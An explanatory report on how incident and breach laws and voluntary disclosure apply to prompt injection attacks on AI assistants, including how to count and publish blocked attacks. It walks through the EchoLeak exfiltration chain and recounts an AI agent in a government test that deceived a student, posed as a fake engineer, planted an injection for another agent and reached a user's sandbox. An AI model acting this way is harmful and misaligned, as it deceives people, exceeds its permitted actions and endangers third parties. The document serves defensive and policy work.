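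*Article 34 Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* of the GDPR requires an organization to tell people about a breach that is "likely to result in a high risk" to them. The GDPR defines a breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. If the assistant never sends the password-reset messages, there is no breach, however much damage the attack could have done.

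The AI laws have higher thresholds. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report such incidents since August 2025. A separate reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, but an email assistant does not normally count as one.

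SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and is mostly about deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It also covers one kind of event that need not cause harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A malicious email from a stranger is far from meeting that description.

CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, explicitly excludes events that threatened information but did not actually endanger it. Its reporting requirement has not taken effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10. CISA had missed its October 2025 deadline, and many commenters wanted a narrower rule. CISA invited further comments in February, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA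 Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

NIS2 comes closer to covering blocked attacks. Article 23(2) requires a company to tell customers who could be affected by a significant cyber threat what they can do about it and, where appropriate, to describe the threat. A threat is significant if its technical features suggest it could cause severe damage. A single email that a classifier caught would not meet that test, but an injection technique that gets past the vendor's defenses half the time might.

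*NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* contains similar advice for providers of public communications services, which in EU law include email providers. It suggests measures such as encryption, which would do little against an injection because the assistant reads the email after decryption. A vendor would have to recommend something more relevant, such as disconnecting the mailbox from the assistant.

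Under DORA, which has applied since January 2025, a bank must report major incidents to its regulator and may report significant threats voluntarily. If a threat could affect its clients, the bank must, where applicable, tell them how to protect themselves. These duties belong to the bank, not to the company that built its AI assistant.

### Near misses under the Cyber Resilience Act

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that reporting under Article 14 of the Act became mandatory on September 11, 2026, more than a year before the Act's technical requirements apply. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have 24 hours from becoming aware of the problem to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. ComplexDiscovery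 (2026) explains that a report about an exploited vulnerability goes through a single platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time.

An email that the classifier drops triggers neither duty. The answer is less clear if the model follows the hidden instruction but other software stops it from forwarding the messages. The attacker has used a weakness in the product, which sounds like an exploited vulnerability. But the Act's preamble describes such vulnerabilities as cases where a security breach has resulted, and here nothing left the mailbox. The definition of a severe incident is broader, because it includes events that are merely capable of damaging a product's ability to protect sensitive data. If the duty applies, a vendor has only 24 hours after discovering such a near miss to send an early warning, so it should get legal advice beforehand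 on whether these cases count.

The Act covers products, including the online services they depend on, but not every online service. So it may apply to an assistant built into a phone app or an operating system, but not to one that people use only through a website.

A central collection of unfixed flaws would also be valuable to attackers. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls the new registry "an extraordinary target". The authorities can delay passing on a report, which limits how many people learn of a flaw before a fix exists.

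### Voluntary reports

Springlex's *Article 30 Voluntary notification of relevant information* (2022) reproduces the NIS2 rule that lets organizations report cyber threats and near misses voluntarily. NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data but was prevented, so the twelfth email qualifies even if a classifier caught it immediately. A voluntary report can't create new obligations for the sender.

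The European Commission originally proposed making reports of significant threats compulsory, but lawmakers settled on voluntary ones. A duty to report every blocked injection would produce too many reports for any regulator to use. Under the assumptions used earlier, a vendor with 100 million users would catch about 950,000 real attacks and raise about a million false alarms every day.

If vendors had to report only near misses in which the model had already begun to follow the attacker, they would file far fewer reports, and each would point to a failed defense. This duty could also discourage vendors from looking for near misses, since they would have to report any they found. Voluntary reporting avoids that problem, but the vendors with the most embarrassing near misses have the least reason to report them.

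### The twelve-email example under these rules

In the original example, a classifier removes the twelfth email before the assistant reads it. No data has leaked and the email poses no unusual threat, so the vendor doesn't have to tell a regulator. Incident law doesn't require a notice to the user either, but good design does, because the summary is incomplete. If the same email has reached many companies, a voluntary report to a national authority could help other companies find their copies.

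Now change one fact, so that the assistant has forwarded the password-reset messages to the attacker.

| Rule | What happens once the messages are gone | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The responsible organization tells a regulator and, because the attacker may be able to take over accounts, the user | 72 hours for the regulator; "without undue delay" for the user |
| NIS2 | A covered vendor reports the incident if it is significant | 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller report |
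| DORA | A financial firm reports the incident if it is major, for example because an employee's account gave access to customers' money | At most 24 hours, and within four hours of classifying it as major |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A manufacturer reports an exploited flaw or a severe incident and informs affected users | 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller report |
| AI Act | Probably nothing, though a lawyer could argue that the leak violated a fundamental right | Without undue delay for the most capable models |
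| CIRCIA | Nothing yet, and one mailbox would probably not qualify under the final rule | 72 hours, once the rule takes effect |
| SB 53 | Nothing | None |

The GDPR duty is the clearest. The responsible organization is usually the vendor for a private account and the employer for a work account. When it is the employer, the vendor must tell the employer without undue delay, so an employee may have to wait for two organizations to act while the attacker already has working reset links. The vendor should get the employer's agreement in advance to warn the employee directly.

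Under an exception reproduced by activeMind.legal, an organization doesn't have to notify the user if it has since made sure that the high risk is no longer likely to materialize. It would be a mistake for a vendor to rely on this exception by arguing that every reset link expired before the attacker opened it, because the links belong to other companies and the vendor usually can't tell whether anyone has used them.

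NIS2 may also require a vendor to report an attack that compromises a single mailbox. Under one test in the EU's 2024 rules, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if a suspected malicious action has compromised customers' data, with no minimum number of customers. A vendor whose assistant counts as a cloud service could therefore have to send an early warning about a single successful injection.

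Most US states also have breach laws, and whether they apply can depend on their wording. California's law covers an email address together with a password, or with a security question and answer, that would open an online account. A working reset link would also open the account, but it is neither a password nor a security question and answer. A vendor should notify the user anyway, because the user still needs to secure the accounts.

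All these deadlines start when the organization learns of the incident. If every defense missed the email, the vendor might not find out for months, or ever.

### Publishing flaws that users can't fix

Software companies have traditionally told customers about a flaw when customers had to install an update. Cloud providers can repair their own servers without customers having to do anything, so for years many of them said nothing about such flaws.

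In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would publish CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services, even if it had already fixed them and customers didn't need to act. A CVE identifier is a software flaw's unique number in a public catalogue, which lets people be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

Microsoft applied this policy to a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found it and showed that an attacker could steal a company's data without the victim clicking anything:

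1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions worded as if they were for the employee, which helps the email get past Microsoft's injection classifier.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential documents.
3. The instructions make Copilot put information from those documents into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. The request passes through a Microsoft service that the browser trusts, and the attacker's server receives the address with the data in it.

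Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published the identifier in June 2025. It rated the flaw critical and told customers they didn't need to do anything. There was no sign that anyone other than the researchers had exploited it.

Under the rule for interrupting users, Copilot shouldn't have shown anyone a notice about EchoLeak, because every answer was complete and users couldn't do anything about the flaw. The public entry was still worthwhile because security teams could consider the flaw when deciding which documents to let Copilot read, and other vendors could check whether their assistants loaded images in the same way. Attackers also learned about the method, but only after it had stopped working on Copilot.

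The same approach suits near misses better than ordinary blocks. If a classifier catches the twelfth email, there is no flaw to catalogue, and giving every malicious email an identifier would fill the catalogue with useless entries. But if the model follows the attacker's instruction and only the last defense stops the attack, the vendor has found a weakness that it needs to fix and that other vendors may share.

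A vendor that reports no victims should also explain how it looked for them. In their study of breach notices, Zou and colleagues warned that readers can mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of risk. Anthropic described its search after four incidents in which a misconfiguration let Claude reach the open internet during cybersecurity tests. It scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents again and no others as severe. Because Anthropic described this method, readers can question whether Claude is a good judge of transcripts about Claude.

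### Telling people whom a failed attack reached

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to decide whom to tell after its agents attacked strangers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given the agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Between July 25 and 28, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

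The project was a network scanner called myNetwork. According to a Reuters account in Carrier Management (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the code and posted a warning. The agent replied that the code was harmless, then created a second account, posing as a German engineer, to support its claim. Demir began to doubt his judgment, but he checked again and stood by his warning. The project's creator rejected the code.

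SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that the agent sent malicious emails to two developers. It also hid a prompt injection in another of the creator's projects, meant for the creator's own coding agent. In the attempt that got furthest, a suspicious user tested some of the malicious code, and the agent briefly had access to that user's sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs, according to a diagram reproduced in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

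AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. Before publishing its account on August 4, AISI told GitHub what the agents had done, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties, including Demir and the project's creator, according to SC Media.

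AISI's account gives no dates for the messages to individuals. GitHub heard within a week, but it isn't clear whether it took one day or ten for Demir to learn that he had been arguing with an AI. He told Reuters he was shocked, because he had thought he was dealing with a human hacker.

The date matters more for the two developers who received malicious emails. On July 28 those emails could still have been unopened in their inboxes, and AISI could have identified the recipients from its records. The best course would have been to send them a short warning that day not to open files from certain addresses, and to explain the rest once investigators understood it. AISI may have done this, but this isn't clear from its public account.

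No incident law clearly required AISI to contact any of these people, since the attempts failed. AISI was still right to contact them, because they had read the agent's messages, received its files and, in Demir's case, been falsely accused in public of being wrong. A blocked attack that never reaches anyone leaves nobody to warn. Vendors should use the same distinction when an attacker takes over a user's assistant. If the assistant sends phishing links to twenty colleagues and nobody clicks, all twenty should still be told, because the links are in their mailboxes. They don't need a message if software stopped the links from being sent.

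AISI's public report was useful because it described the institute's own mistakes. Some agents had received the wrong instructions for their task, and the tests ran without live monitoring. AISI also admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. The report left out the names of the people involved, which is a sensible default because someone who has just defeated an attacker may not want the attention. Demir later chose to speak to Reuters.

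### What counts of blocked attacks can show

Vendors mostly report blocked attacks as numbers. Google, for example, has published a block rate of more than 99.9% for Gmail and occasional totals of its warnings about state-backed attackers. Numbers can reveal trends that no single case would. But a large number of blocked attacks makes both the threat and the product look impressive, and customers can rarely check it.

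An organization can accurately report the same events with different numbers, depending on what it counts. AISI ran its challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, most of them part of one agent's sustained effort. It could accurately have reported one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. The share of runs with unsanctioned actions was about 8% overall but 21% (9 of 43) for Mythos 5, because only one of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions used OpenAI's model.

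Inconsistent categories cause similar problems. The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, includes an AI-generated explanation that counts the attempt itself as harm to the software community. AISI reported no harm from the same events. Adding up entries from both sources would mix failed attacks with attacks that hurt someone.

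Changes over time are especially easy to misread. A total can double because attackers sent twice as many injections, because the assistant gained users, or because the vendor made its classifier more sensitive. In the earlier example of a million items, the better classifier raised about 195 flags and the worse one about 5,095, though both caught the same 95 attacks. A vendor that switched from the better classifier to the worse one could advertise 26 times as many blocked attacks while stopping no more real attacks.

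Microsoft's search for invisible characters could have produced a misleading statistic of this kind, but the company published the number together with the harmless explanation for the surge.

Google's April 2026 study of public web pages, *AI threats in the wild*, is a better model for reporting than a total of blocked attacks. It counted injections found on the web instead of attacks Google had stopped, so a high number did not make Google's defenses look better. It also sorted the injections by purpose, so readers could tell pranks from attacks. The reported rise in malicious injections is harder to use, because an increase from a small base may mean little to an ordinary user, and a study of public web pages can't measure attacks in private mailboxes.

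### What a useful report would include

A vendor could publish a short report every three months. The figures in this example are invented:

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Items the assistant read | 10 billion |
| Items the defenses flagged | 1.95 million |
| Estimated real attacks among them | 910,000 to 1 million, based on a random sample of 2,000 that people reviewed |
| Main purposes | Fraud aimed at the reader, data theft, distorted summaries, pranks |
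| Near misses, in which the model began to follow the attacker | 300, with a description of each flaw the vendor fixed |
| Attacks later found to have succeeded | 12, with the number of affected users and how long it took to tell them |
| Changes in how the vendor detects or counts attacks | A new classifier since the second month |

The same vendor could advertise that it had blocked nearly two million attacks, though about half of what it blocked would have been harmless. The 300 near misses and 12 successful attacks would be far more useful to a customer choosing an assistant. But a vendor has the most reason to leave those figures out, and publishing them would make competitors that look less carefully for attacks appear safer. An outside reviewer could reduce that problem by checking how carefully each vendor had looked. AISI said it would have METR, an independent evaluator of AI models,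 review AISI's own incident.

The number of undetected attacks is the hardest to estimate. If classifiers miss five attacks in every million items, reviewers would have to read about 600,000 randomly chosen items to find three of them, and they would be reading people's private email. A vendor can do better by running newer classifiers over old items and by planting harmless test attacks in its own accounts to measure how many get through. It should label the result as an estimate and explain the method.

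Public reports need less technical detail than reports to regulators. They can leave out which defense stopped each kind of attack, since that information would mostly help attackers. The vendor should wait to publish details of a near miss until it has fixed the flaw and warned any other company whose product shares it.

Regulators are in the best position to encourage common definitions, which would let readers compare vendors. CISA's new reporting form, which Mascellino describes, uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, so that incidents at different organizations are easier to connect. In the EU, national authorities already pass on the notifications they receive, and under the NIS2 provisions reproduced by Springlex (2022), ENISA shares its findings on them with national governments and response teams every six months. If vendors reported near misses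 in a common format, ENISA could publish combined figures without identifying any company, and a vendor would risk less by reporting its own figures honestly.
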